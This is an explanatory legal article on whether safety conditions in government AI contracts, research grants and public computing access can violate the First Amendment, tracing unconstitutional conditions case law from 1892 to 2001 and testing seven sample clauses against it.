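# Safety practices as conditions of government AI contracts, grants and computing access under the First Amendment

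## How a safety requirement in a contract or grant becomes a free speech question

The First Amendment forbids government from "abridging the freedom of speech". Most free speech cases concern laws that ban or punish speech, but some concern conditions, which are requirements that a recipient must accept to get money or another benefit from government. Under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, government sometimes may not require a recipient to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even if it could refuse the benefit altogether.

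The free speech issue arises with three benefits that federal, state and local governments offer AI companies and researchers: contracts to buy AI systems, research grants, and time on public computers. The computer time matters to university laboratories because most can't afford the computing power that large models need. In return for these benefits, officials can ask for safety practices, such as testing a model for dangerous or faulty behaviour, securing it against theft and tampering, and disclosing what its developer knows about its risks.

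A city that buys a chatbot to answer questions about housing benefits might require the vendor to show, before delivery, that the chatbot does not invent eligibility rules. A public computing program might require researchers who train a model on its machines to keep the model's weights (its learned parameters) on encrypted servers. A science agency that funds a study of how people trick chatbots into harmful answers might require the researchers to publish their findings.

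Real contract terms tend to combine such demands. In early 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, proposed a clause titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. According to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), the clause would have been included in every GSA solicitation and contract for AI capabilities, with terms on data rights, disclosure, security and performance. The law firm PilieroMazza reported that a June revision limited the clause to contracts in which a large language model processes government data.

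### Why government may not attach any terms it likes

The Constitution does not require a city to buy a chatbot or Congress to fund a laboratory. If the government may refuse to do either, it seems odd that it may not attach conditions when it agrees. This is the argument that the greater power to withhold a benefit includes the lesser power to grant it conditionally. On this view, the recipient loses nothing because it had no right to the benefit. A vendor that dislikes the terms can decline them and be no worse off than before the offer.

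American courts have rejected the greater-power argument in that broad form, after a struggle that goes back to the 1890s. Sullivan's *Unconstitutional Conditions and the Distribution of Liberty* describes a "battle of slogans" in which a rival maxim prevailed, that government cannot do indirectly what it cannot do directly. The encyclopedia entry *Unconstitutional Conditions* illustrates this maxim with *Sherbert v. Verner* (1963). South Carolina had refused unemployment benefits to a Seventh-day Adventist who would not take a job that required Saturday work. The Supreme Court held that withholding the money penalised her religious practice, and its reasoning also applies to speech.

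The second slogan reflects a worry that government could use money to get speech it cannot compel. A legislature cannot order companies to praise its policies, but it might get the same praise by paying for it or by refusing to do business with companies that withhold it. Justice William Brennan, who did most to build the doctrine in First Amendment cases, reasoned that in a large welfare state, losing a benefit can deter people from using their rights as effectively as a criminal fine. A companion entry, *Unconstitutional Conditions (Update)*, traces his view to an assumption that a government with enough market power could distort public debate with rewards as well as penalties. Levine, Nash and Schapiro's *The Unconstitutional Conditions Vacuum in Criminal Procedure* quotes a 2005 criminal case in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, similarly warned of a government "striking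 lopsided deals" and gradually wearing down constitutional protections.

The worry is probably more serious the more the recipient needs the benefit. A company with thousands of private customers can do without a city contract more easily than a university group can do without public computing if it has no other way to study large models.

Neither slogan settles a case by itself. Simons, writing in the *San Diego Law Review*, defends a narrow version of each and separates them by whether the government has made a threat or an offer. A threat would leave someone worse off than some starting point if she refuses the condition, while an offer would leave her better off if she accepts it. The starting point is hard to choose. If an agency tells a vendor it has used for ten years that it will not renew the contract without a new term, the proposal is an offer compared with having no contract and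 a threat compared with the usual renewal.

The doctrine also has a limit. The government may impose as a condition any requirement that it could constitutionally impose directly. Thomas McCoy's *Unconstitutional Conditions Doctrine*, published by the Free Speech Center, calls this a direct corollary and cites *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006). Congress had threatened universities with the loss of federal money if their law schools kept military recruiters out, and the Supreme Court upheld the condition because Congress could have required the access directly. Much therefore depends on whether a safety requirement in an AI contract affects speech at all. One that does not will rarely raise a First Amendment problem, though a vendor may have other objections.

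### Speech and conduct

Testing a model looks like conduct, much as crash-testing a car does. So does guarding its weights, which involves locks, passwords and staff checks. Publishing a risk report is speech. Giving test results to an agency in confidence is less clearly speech, because the audience is a single office, but the company must still put information into words for someone else to read.

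In March 2026, the Supreme Court redrew the line between speech and conduct in *Chiles v. Salazar*, a case about a Colorado law that barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with her clients, argued that the law censored her. Colorado replied that it was regulating treatment, a kind of conduct. Eight justices sided with Chiles. They accepted that the law might regulate conduct when applied to physical interventions, for example, but concluded that it regulated only speech when applied to her, and that a state cannot change that with "mere labels". By the same logic, an agency cannot turn a duty to publish into conduct by calling it a safety practice.

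The majority left room for rules that affect speech only incidentally, and named two situations. In the first, a law restricts speech because the speech is bound up with separately unlawful conduct, as when someone advertises contraband. In the second, a law restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its message, as when a ban on outdoor fires applies to a protester who burns a flag. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, would have given more weight to the main purpose of the law at issue, which she saw as regulating medical treatment.

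Having principled reasons for its conduct does not by itself turn a company's conduct into speech. In Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?*, the law professor Michael Dorf imagines a firm that sells humane animal traps to the National Park Service and refuses to let the agency use them for killing wolves. The firm's views about wolves motivate the refusal, and it may announce those views, but Dorf argues that the refusal itself is not speech. He was writing about the AI company Anthropic, which sued the federal government in 2026 after a dispute over contract limits on military uses of its models. He added that a demand for custom-made expression would raise a speech claim, as would evidence that officials were really punishing what the company had said.

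Once a rule does reach speech, the outcome depends heavily on how closely a court examines it. There are three usual levels:

- Strict scrutiny requires government to prove that its rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Courts generally apply it to rules based on the content of speech, and few rules survive.
- Intermediate scrutiny requires an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and a rule that does not burden substantially more speech than that interest calls for.
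- Rational-basis review requires only a rational connection between the rule and a legitimate government interest. Most rules pass.

Courts are most critical of viewpoint discrimination, which means treating speakers differently because of the opinion they express. In *Chiles*, the Supreme Court called it "an egregious form" of content regulation and faulted the lower courts for applying rational-basis review.

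Courts developed these levels mainly for laws that regulate the public. When they judge a condition, they may first ask other questions, such as whether it applies only to the funded program (the activity that the government's money or contract pays for) or also to the recipient's other activities.

### Whether code, training choices and outputs are speech

An AI model is hard to place in this scheme. It is software, its developer shapes how it responds, and its output is often prose. Each of these features is the basis for a separate free speech argument, and a court could accept one and reject the others.

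In the oldest line of cases, three federal appeals courts considered around the turn of the century whether programmers who publish code are speaking. The Ninth Circuit, in *Bernstein* (1999), found that cryptographers use source code, the version people can read, to express ideas to one another, though the court later withdrew the opinion. In *Junger* (2000), the Sixth Circuit treated source code in general as protected, comparing it to a musical score. In *Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit extended coverage to object code, the version meant for machines, when one programmer passes it to another. But it upheld the law in question under intermediate scrutiny because the law targeted the code's ability to unlock encrypted DVDs.

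The Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) is more sceptical. The company distributes computer files for making guns on 3D printers, and New Jersey had made it a crime to send such files to people without a manufacturer's licence. The court held that the First Amendment covers code only where the use that the law burdens communicates ideas. Judges must consider the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code conveys. The court also rejected the comparison between code and a musical score, reasoning that a score has no purely functional use. It used the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example that robbing a bank may teach others how to do it, but nobody has a First Amendment right to rob a bank. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain what its files did or expressed.

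Under that test, model weights seem hard for a developer to defend as speech, because they are long lists of numbers that a computer processes and that people do not ordinarily read as text. A researcher who shares them so that colleagues can study them would have a better argument than a company shipping a product. The test may not last. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether communicative code is covered "without more", and says that the appeals courts are split. New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, 2026, according to the Supreme Court's docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). The justices have not yet said whether they will take the case.

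The argument that training choices are expressive starts from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's decisions about what to show in its main feeds as editorial expression. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) extends that reasoning to AI firms' choices of training data, model objectives and guardrails. The AI company xAI made a similar claim in a suit against Colorado, calling the development of a model an "expressive act" (JURIST, *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*). But *Moody* was not about chatbots, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in her concurrence, asked whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners leave it to an AI tool to work out what is hateful. That doubt applies with some force to training choices. At a September 2026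 panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center took a middle position, saying that some of what developers do to build a chatbot is expressive and a lot of it is not.

The better argument for protecting AI outputs may rest on readers' rights. At the same panel, Barthold pointed out that Aristotle is dead and has no First Amendment rights, but Americans still have a right to read him. A chatbot's user could similarly claim a right to receive its answers, even if software has no rights. The harder cases involve systems that act with little human direction. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* asks when the law should protect outputs that lack any meaningful human expressive contribution, and notes that First Amendment law has no worked-out answer.

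Courts have said little so far about whether AI output is speech. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal district judge in Orlando, let a mother's suit go forward against Character Technologies, whose chatbot her teenage son had used before his suicide. The company had compared its chatbots to characters in video games (Akin Gump, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, 2025). Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage. She did let the company assert its users' right to receive it (Cheddar, *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*). The free speech group FIRE criticised the order as a break with how courts have treated earlier media. The case then settled without a definitive ruling (Lyons, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, 2026). The same question came up in October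 2026 in a suit against OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

Whether a model's outputs are speech matters to purchasing because many safety tests assess those outputs. Suppose an agency will buy only a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. That requirement is a performance specification, like a minimum battery life, if the model's answers are nobody's speech, but if they are speech, the agency has set a rule about content. A court would then have to decide whether the government may set such a rule for a product it is buying.

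### Government buyers and private ones

These limits apply to government, not to private customers. The First Amendment's text refers only to Congress, but courts apply it to every level of American government. A bank or a hospital chain may refuse to deal with any AI vendor that will not publish its test results or endorse the customer's views on AI risk. The vendor may have a complaint under some other law, but it has no First Amendment claim against the customer. It could have a First Amendment claim against a city that put the same requirements in its contract.

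The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* explains that a state's judges exercise state power when they use tort law to punish speech. AI companies can therefore raise the First Amendment against private plaintiffs like the ones in Florida.

### Seven model clauses

Each sample clause below contains a single demand, so that its legal problem is easier to see. In the publication clause, a "frontier model" is an AI model among the most capable at a given time. The "contractor" is the company selling to the government, and the "recipient" is a researcher with a grant or computing access.

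| Clause | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Test clause | "Before delivery, the Contractor shall run the safety tests in Attachment A on the model it is selling to the Agency. The Agency will accept the model only if it passes." |
| Security clause | "The Contractor shall protect the purchased model, including its weights, to the standard in Attachment B." |
| Report clause | "The Contractor shall give the Agency the results of its safety tests on the purchased model. The Agency shall keep the results confidential." |
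| Publication clause | "The Contractor shall publish a safety policy and risk assessments covering all of its frontier models, and shall keep them current." |
| Whole-company clause | "The Contractor shall test and secure every model it makes to the standards in Attachments A and B, including models it sells only to private customers." |
| Pledge clause | "The Contractor shall adopt the following position and state it on its website: 'Advanced AI threatens human survival, and its development should slow down.'" |
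| Review clause | "The Recipient shall send the Agency any manuscript containing findings that could help someone cause serious harm, and shall not publish it without the Agency's written approval." |

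## 1892 to 1989: How courts came to limit conditions on public benefits

### A policeman with no right to his job

The best-known statement of the greater-power argument comes from a case about a police officer's dismissal. The mayor of New Bedford, Massachusetts, dismissed John McAuliffe after finding that he had broken a department rule against soliciting money or other aid for any political purpose. McAuliffe asked the state's highest court to reinstate him, arguing that the rule violated his right to express his political opinions.

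The court ruled against McAuliffe in 1892, in *McAuliffe v. Mayor & Bd. of Aldermen*. Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., who later joined the U.S. Supreme Court, wrote that McAuliffe might have a right to talk politics, but "he has no constitutional right to be a policeman". Holmes observed that most employees agree to give up some of their freedom to speak, just as they give up their freedom to be idle. He concluded that McAuliffe could not complain about the city's terms because he had taken the job on them.

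The opinion is narrower than its famous line, because Holmes said that the city could impose any "reasonable" condition, though he doubted whether judges could review the city's view of what was reasonable. The case also did not test the First Amendment. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *McAuliffe v. Mayor of New Bedford* notes that the Supreme Court had not yet applied the Bill of Rights to the states, so Holmes was presumably discussing the Massachusetts constitution. Still, his reasoning would give an AI vendor few grounds to challenge even the pledge clause, since nobody has a constitutional right to sell chatbots to the government.

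### The fruit hauler, the veteran and the professor

The Supreme Court first moved away from this view in business cases. Some states had admitted out-of-state companies only if they promised to keep their lawsuits out of federal court. By 1922 the Court had settled that a state could not demand that promise, and in 1926 it applied the same idea to a trucking firm.

Frost & Frost Trucking carried citrus fruit over California's highways under a single private contract. State law required such haulers to get a certificate from the Railroad Commission. California's supreme court read the law to mean that, to use the roads, a hauler also had to become a common carrier, a business that serves the public at large under state regulation of its rates. The court conceded that California could not order a private hauler to become a common carrier, but it reasoned that because the state could keep haulers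 off its roads, it could make becoming one a condition of using them.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Frost & Frost Trucking Co. v. Railroad Commission of California* (1926) rejected that reasoning. Justice George Sutherland assumed that California could close its highways to the firm, but wrote that the state had no power to make the firm a common carrier and could not gain that power by making common-carrier status a condition of a permit. The firm had to choose "between the rock and the whirlpool", either giving up a privilege that might be vital to its livelihood or accepting a burden that the Constitution forbade. Sutherland also feared that a government that could demand one right in return for a favour could demand all of them.

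Sutherland kept the greater-power argument as the general rule but made an exception for conditions that required the surrender of constitutional rights. It also mattered to him that the law did nothing to protect the highways and seemed designed to shield common carriers from competition. Holmes dissented, joined by Justice Louis Brandeis. He considered the law an ordinary traffic measure and quoted an earlier opinion's statement that the power to exclude "generally includes the lesser power to condition".

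*Frost* rested on a business's rights under the Due Process Clause, and from the late 1930s the Court largely stopped using that clause to strike down economic regulation. But *Frost*'s reasoning about conditions survived in speech cases.

From 1954, California required veterans who claimed a property-tax exemption to swear that they did not advocate overthrowing the government by force or supporting a foreign enemy in wartime. Lawrence Speiser, a veteran and lawyer, struck the oath from his form and lost the exemption. He argued his own case before the Supreme Court and won by seven votes to one, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Speiser v. Randall*.

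In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), Justice Brennan compared the lost tax exemption to a fine for speech, and it made no difference that the state called it a "privilege" or a "bounty". He also distinguished earlier cases that allowed loyalty oaths for public employees and union officers. Those oaths kept people out of positions they might misuse. Speiser would still be a veteran without the exemption, so denying it didn't remove him from any position and could only punish him.

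The Court actually held only that the state could not make taxpayers prove that they had not engaged in criminal advocacy. Brennan reasoned that people who carry that burden will avoid lawful speech too. California's courts had said that the exclusion covered only speech that the state could constitutionally treat as a crime, and Brennan assumed, without deciding, that the state could withhold the exemption from people who engaged in such speech. Justice Hugo Black would have gone further and treated the whole scheme as a tax on belief.

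The Court stated the principle most broadly in a case about a public job, as Holmes's policeman case had been. Robert Sindermann had taught in the Texas state college system for ten years, the last four at Odessa Junior College on one-year contracts. As president of a teachers' association, he testified before the legislature and publicly supported making Odessa a four-year college, which its regents opposed. A newspaper also ran an advertisement bearing his name that sharply criticised the regents. In May 1969 the regents let his contract lapse. They issued a press release accusing him of insubordination but gave him no official reasons and no hearing.

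A trial judge ruled against Sindermann because his contract had ended and the college had no tenure system. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), Justice Potter Stewart wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that Sindermann's lack of a right to the job was "immaterial" to his free speech claim. The government may deny a benefit for many reasons, but not because of a person's protected speech. Otherwise it could penalise that speech and get a result that it "could not command directly", a phrase Stewart took from *Speiser*. The regents denied retaliating, and the Court did not decide whether they had, but sent the case back so that Sindermann could try to prove it.

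By 1972, Holmes's answer to McAuliffe was no longer enough to defeat a free speech claim, because the government could not take away a benefit because of what a person said, even if that person had no right to the benefit.

### Penalising speech and declining to pay for it

Taken literally, that principle could require the government to fund almost anyone, because a lobbyist who was denied a grant could say that the government refused a benefit because of speech. The Court avoided this result by distinguishing a penalty from a refusal to subsidise. Justice Harry Blackmun, drawing on an older opinion by Justice William Douglas, gave an example from tax law. Congress may refuse to let a business deduct its lobbying costs, but it may not take away all of the business's deductions because it lobbies. Likewise, an agency could decline to pay for an AI vendor's lobbying trips, but it would penalise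 speech if it stopped paying for the vendor's chatbot because of those trips.

Blackmun was writing in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington*, a 1983 U.S. Supreme Court case. Taxation With Representation, a nonprofit that promoted its view of the public interest in tax policy, applied for status under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which would have let its donors deduct their gifts. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) refused because the group planned substantial lobbying, which section 501(c)(3) does not allow. Groups that lobby can still be exempt from income tax under section 501(c)(4), but their donors get no deduction.

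The justices ruled unanimously against the group. Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that a tax deduction works much like a cash grant, so the group was asking the public to help pay for its lobbying. Congress had refused to subsidise the lobbying, but it had not punished the group for it. The group could put its other work in a 501(c)(3) organisation and its lobbying in a 501(c)(4) affiliate, as its two predecessor organisations had done. As far as the Court could tell, the IRS required only that the two be separately incorporated and keep records showing that deductible gifts did not pay for lobbying.

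The group also complained that veterans' organisations could lobby with tax-deductible donations. Rehnquist replied that Congress may subsidise some speakers and not others. He left open the case of a subsidy designed to suppress "dangerous ideas", but found no sign of that here, because veterans' groups could receive deductible donations whatever they said.

Blackmun agreed with the result, but he and two colleagues thought it depended entirely on the charity's ability to speak through an affiliate. Section 501(c)(3) alone, he pointed out, penalizes a charity by taking the tax benefit away from all of its work once lobbying becomes a substantial part of it. The affiliate avoided this problem because the charity could still speak through it, but it would no longer do so if the IRS limited the charity's control over what the affiliate said. In Blackmun's view, speech by someone a silenced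 speaker does not control is no substitute for the speaker's own.

A year later, the Court considered a law that provided no such outlet. It barred noncommercial educational stations from "editorializing", or broadcasting their management's own opinions on public issues, if they took grants from the Corporation for Public Broadcasting. Pacifica, a nonprofit with five radio stations, wanted to air editorials and sued.

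In *FCC v. League of Women Voters of California* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the ban by five votes to four. In most of his majority opinion, Brennan treated the ban as a regulation of broadcasting, which has its own First Amendment rules, and found it poorly suited to its goals. For example, the government said it wanted to keep stations from becoming outlets for their owners' opinions, but a station could air the same opinions by inviting a guest who held them. A disclaimer could have told listeners that an editorial did not represent the government's views.

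Brennan turned only then to the government's argument that Congress was simply declining to pay for editorials, which it had not made in the trial court. He imagined a station that got 1% of its income from federal grants. The ban would stop the station from editorialising even with the other 99%, because the law gave it no way to keep federal and nonfederal money apart. If Congress let stations set up affiliates that used their facilities to editorialise with nonfederal money, he added, the law would "plainly be valid".

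*Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983) and *FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984) would probably each have come out the other way if the charity had been unable to lobby through an affiliate and the stations had been able to editorialize through one. A charity without that option would have lost its tax benefits for lobbying, even if no deductible gifts had paid for it. A station could have editorialized through an affiliate without losing its grant.

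Rehnquist dissented in the second case, arguing that a station could not separate federal money from its editorials because the grants paid for salaries and equipment that supported everything it broadcast. The real federal share was also between 20% and 30%, not 1%. He would have asked only whether the condition was rationally related to the purpose of the grant and not aimed mainly at suppressing ideas. He may well have been right about the economics, but a deductible gift to a charity can also free other money for lobbying, and his own opinion a year earlier had accepted separate incorporation and good records as enough separation. Justice John Paul Stevens also dissented. He feared that government money would make broadcasters flatter the government, and thought that a neutral ban on all editorials protected against this.

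The Court built on the idea of separable activities in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), which turned on the limits of a funded program.

### What makes a condition suspect

These cases establish that some conditions are unconstitutional, but for different reasons. The Supreme Court stressed compulsion in *Frost*, punishment in *Speiser* and *Perry*, and where the money goes in the 1983 and 1984 cases. In the 1980s several law professors looked for a theory behind these decisions, which Sullivan described as a doctrine in search of one.

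Coercion is the most intuitive possible explanation of why some conditions are wrong. It fits Sutherland's description of a trucker with no real choice, but it does not easily explain what is wrong with a condition that people could easily refuse. For example, a contract term requiring an AI company to praise the mayor seems wrong even if the company does not need the city's business.

Seth Kreimer's 1984 article shifted attention from how hard the choice is to the starting point, or baseline, for judging a condition. Simons's distinction between threats and offers also depends on this baseline. Kreimer proposed that judges could find it by looking at what the person had before, how the government treats similar people, or what the government would do if it could not impose the condition. If an agency would have bought a vendor's chatbot anyway, but adds a term forbidding the vendor to criticise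 the agency, then losing the sale for refusing the term is a penalty under the third test. However, the three baselines can conflict, and officials' plans are hard to prove.

In 1988, Richard Epstein traced the problem to the state's bargaining power. A state that owns all the highways can extract terms that a private road owner with competitors could not. People may also accept such terms individually even though they would all be better off if everyone refused. In a later book, Epstein hoped to limit government deals while still allowing useful projects to proceed, according to FEE's *Bargaining with the State* (1994), a review that presents the doctrine as a limit on state power.

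Sullivan focuses on how conditions shift power, even when each recipient is content with the bargain. The doctrine preserves a private sphere that the state does not run, and keeps government neutral among people who use their rights differently. It also prevents people who depend on public benefits from having fewer rights than people who do not. Two laboratories might want to publish the same finding about a flaw in a model. If one owns its computers and the other borrows the government's, a ban on publication by borrowers would silence only the poorer one. Sullivan's account explains why consent is not a complete defence, but it gives judges little guidance on how large a shift in power is too large.

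Mitchell Berman later tried to rebuild the coercion theory without baselines. He asked whether it would be wrong for the government to carry out its threat. If an agency withholds a contract to punish or burden speech, both the withholding and the threat are unconstitutional. If the agency has a legitimate reason, such as not wanting to pay for the speech, it may warn in advance that it will withhold the contract. This test fits the distinction between penalties and subsidies well, but it depends heavily on proof of the government's purpose.

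Philip Hamburger objects to the focus on recipients. In his view, the Constitution limits what government may do, and a private party cannot expand the government's power by agreeing to a deal. Kozel, reviewing Hamburger's *Purchasing Submission* (2021), sums up its thesis as "What the government wants, the government buys." On this account, conditions let officials control people without passing a binding law. *Extortionary Governance*, a review in Law & Liberty, finds the book largely persuasive but calls for more examples and clearer lines between the book's overlapping categories.

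Some scholars doubt that any general theory is possible. In *Is There An Unconstitutional Conditions Doctrine?*, Sunstein (1989) argued that the problems differ too much from one right to another. He would have courts ask whether a particular condition burdens a particular right in a troubling way and, if so, whether the government can justify it. In *Are State Constitutional Rights for Sale?*, Levine, Nash and Schapiro (2022) still found gaps and inconsistencies in the doctrine and urged states to develop their own versions.

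Sunstein's position describes the courts' practice better than the rival positions do. The Court never adopted any of the professors' theories, and it decided most of the speech cases up to 1984 on narrower questions, such as whether the recipient could still speak with its own money.

### One small contract and a large private business

Suppose an AI developer earns $1 billion a year, including $1 million from a federal contract for a chatbot that answers farmers' questions about loans. If a contract term restricts the company's speech, the agency cannot defend that term just by saying that the company had no right to the contract and signed voluntarily.

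The agency could forbid the company to spend the contract money on lobbying about AI laws. A term forbidding the company to criticise federal AI policy at all would look much more like the ban on editorials, since it would control what the company says with the 99.9% of its income that comes from elsewhere. The contract's small size makes the overreach easier to see, but a company that got half its income from the government could make the same argument about the other half.

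Safety terms usually require a company to act rather than stay silent, whereas the editorial ban was struck down because it suppressed opinion. Nothing in these cases threatens the test clause or the security clause as applied to the loan chatbot. The whole-company clause also applies to the private business, but there it mainly requires testing and security. The developer would first have to show that the required tests burden its speech.

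The pledge clause is closer to California's oath, but *Speiser* does not settle whether the clause is constitutional, because the Court decided that case on the burden of proof. A separate affiliate is also a poor remedy for a company that must profess a belief, a problem the Court addressed in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013). The cases of this period offer little guidance on the publication clause, which compels factual disclosures about the whole business.

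According to the Free Speech Center, courts uphold a speech restriction that is reasonably necessary for performing a government contract, as with the secrecy duties of Central Intelligence Agency employees in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). That reasoning could support a duty not to reveal farmers' loan records, but not a ban on criticising farm policy. By 1989, courts had not settled whether a business that sells to the government has the protection against retaliation that Sindermann had as an employee.

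## 1991 to 2003: When government may control the speech it pays for

The cases up to 1989 mostly protected what recipients said with their own money and left open how far government may direct speech that public money pays for. The Supreme Court then gave two answers that are hard to reconcile, ruling against doctors in family-planning clinics in 1991 and for lawyers who represented the poor in 2001.

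### What clinic doctors could not discuss

In 1970, Congress created a grant program for family-planning clinics, known as Title X, and barred the use of its money in programs "where abortion is a method of family planning". The government at first let clinics give pregnant patients neutral counselling about abortion. In 1988, the Department of Health and Human Services ended that policy with new regulations, which the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) upheld. The regulations imposed three conditions:

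- A Title X project could not counsel patients about abortion as a method of family planning or refer them to an abortion provider, even if they asked. It had to give every pregnant patient a list of providers of prenatal care or social services.
- The project could not promote abortion as a method of family planning, for example by lobbying, suing or supplying speakers.
- The project had to be "physically and financially separate" from these activities. Separate accounts were not enough. Officials would also consider whether the project had its own staff and premises.

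Several grantees and doctors sued before the department had applied the rules to anyone, so they had to show that the rules were invalid in every situation. They lost by five votes to four.

Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, reasoned that the government may prefer childbirth to abortion, spend its money accordingly, and decide what its programs cover. Title X covered care before conception, so the government could stop a project's doctors from providing prenatal care or counselling about abortion. In his view, this kept staff to the work that Congress had funded and did not suppress an idea. If such limits were unconstitutional, he warned, Congress could not pay to promote democracy abroad without also paying to promote communism and fascism.

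The challengers also argued that clinics had to give up their right to speak about abortion to get the money. Rehnquist answered by distinguishing the grantee from its Title X project. A health organisation could still perform abortions and campaign for abortion rights outside the project, and its employees could say what they liked when they were not working for the project. The ban on editorials, by contrast, had applied to the whole station. Rehnquist's distinction resembled the earlier separate-affiliate idea, but it was more expensive to follow because a clinic might need a second set of rooms and staff.

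Rehnquist quickly dismissed two practical objections. Title X projects had to contribute some money of their own, so the first objection was that the rules restricted speech partly paid for with private money. He replied that a grantee accepts this when it takes the grant, and could decline the grant. The second was that many patients were too poor to see another doctor. He replied that they were no worse off than if Congress had never created Title X. Both replies come close to the greater-power argument.

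Still, Rehnquist denied that public funding always justifies control over speech. He noted that universities are a traditional sphere of free expression, where vague or overbroad conditions on funding are unconstitutional. He left open whether the doctor-patient relationship deserves similar protection, because the rules did not require doctors to present as their own any opinion they did not hold. The pledge clause would require an AI vendor to present such an opinion as its own.

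Justice Harry Blackmun wrote in dissent that the Court had never before upheld viewpoint-based suppression of speech just because the speakers depended on public money. The rules banned advocacy for abortion but not against it. He argued that a woman who visits a clinic expects her doctor not to withhold relevant information. Strict bookkeeping, he wrote, could have kept federal money out of abortion work without silencing anyone. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor also dissented, but she would have avoided the constitutional question by reading the statute more narrowly.

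Blackmun had the better argument on viewpoint. The program's limit to care before conception can explain why a clinic need not discuss pregnancy at all, but it explains less well why staff had to direct every pregnant patient towards prenatal care and none towards abortion.

### How *Rust* became a case about government speech

Four years later, the Court explained *Rust* differently in a case about a student newspaper. Ronald Rosenberger, a student at the University of Virginia, had founded a paper with a Christian perspective. Gillman, Graber and Whittington explain in *Rosenberger v. Rector and Visitors of University of Virginia* that his group was eligible to ask the university's student activity fund to reimburse some of its costs. The university refused to pay for printing the paper because of its religious content.

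The Court ruled for Rosenberger in 1995. It acknowledged that government may choose the content of its own message (government speech), even when it enlists private parties to deliver it, and cited *Rust* as an example. But the student fund paid for private groups to express their own views, so the university could not discriminate among those views, even though it had too little money to fund everyone.

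The usual justification for government speech is that voters who dislike what their government says can elect people who will say something else. This justification fits *Rust* poorly, because a patient whose doctor advises her in private may not know that the message is the government's. The Court later acknowledged that the *Rust* majority had not expressly relied on government speech.

### Vague standards for choosing artists

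Government also influences speech when it chooses whom to fund. In 1989, Congress learned that grants from the federal National Endowment for the Arts (NEA) had helped pay for exhibitions of Robert Mapplethorpe's homoerotic photographs and for Andres Serrano's photograph of a crucifix in urine. Congress cut the agency's budget by $45,000, the amount the two exhibits had received. In 1990, it told the NEA to judge applications by artistic merit while considering "general standards of decency" and respect for the public's diverse beliefs and values.

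Four performance artists argued that this language was vague and discriminated by viewpoint. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998). O'Connor, now writing for the majority, called the standards "undeniably opaque" and said they could raise serious problems in a criminal law. But she reasoned that vagueness matters less when government acts "as patron rather than as sovereign". The NEA had to turn down most applicants, and "artistic excellence" is no clearer a standard than decency. The student fund at Virginia had been open to any group with an educational purpose, so the university had not needed to judge the quality of applicants' work.

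O'Connor stressed that Congress had only told the NEA to consider decency and had not barred any kind of art. She wrote that the Court would face a different case if the agency used its subjective standards to penalise disfavoured viewpoints. Justice Antonin Scalia thought the law plainly favoured some viewpoints but was constitutional anyway.

*Finley* would let a science agency rank proposals for AI safety research by a criterion as loose as "public benefit". It offers less support for a vague condition that binds researchers after they win a grant, since O'Connor pointed out that the decency language placed no conditions on grants. In 1991, a trial court had already struck down a vague NEA condition that required grantees to certify that they would not spend the money on work the agency might consider obscene. The NEA did not appeal.

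### What funded lawyers could not argue

The Legal Services Corporation passes federal money to hundreds of local organisations that give free legal help to people who cannot afford a lawyer. In 1996, Congress barred those organisations from taking part in efforts to reform the welfare system. It let them represent individuals claiming benefits, but only if the case did not challenge existing law.

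As the Corporation read the rule, a funded lawyer could argue that a welfare office had the facts wrong, misread a statute, or followed a policy that broke existing law. The lawyer could not argue that a state welfare statute conflicted with a federal one, or that either statute violated the Constitution. If such an issue came up during a case, the lawyer had to withdraw. The Corporation told the justices that a lawyer could not answer a judge who asked whether a statute raised a constitutional concern.

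The U.S. Supreme Court struck down this restriction by five votes to four in *Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez* (2001). Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote the opinion, and Justice David Souter joined it. Both had voted for the government in *Rust*.

The government argued that *Rust* let it define the kind of litigation it wanted to fund. Kennedy replied that *Rust*, unlike this case, involved government speech. In a welfare case, the government's lawyer delivers its message, and the funded lawyer speaks for a client on the other side. Congress had set up the program to support that private speech.

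Kennedy next argued that the restriction distorted the usual working of the courts. Judges rely on lawyers to raise every reasonable argument. If one group of lawyers had to leave out constitutional arguments, judges and the public would doubt whether those lawyers had given full advice or presented the whole case. The restriction would create two tiers of cases and shield welfare laws from review, even though it is the courts' job to decide whether laws are valid.

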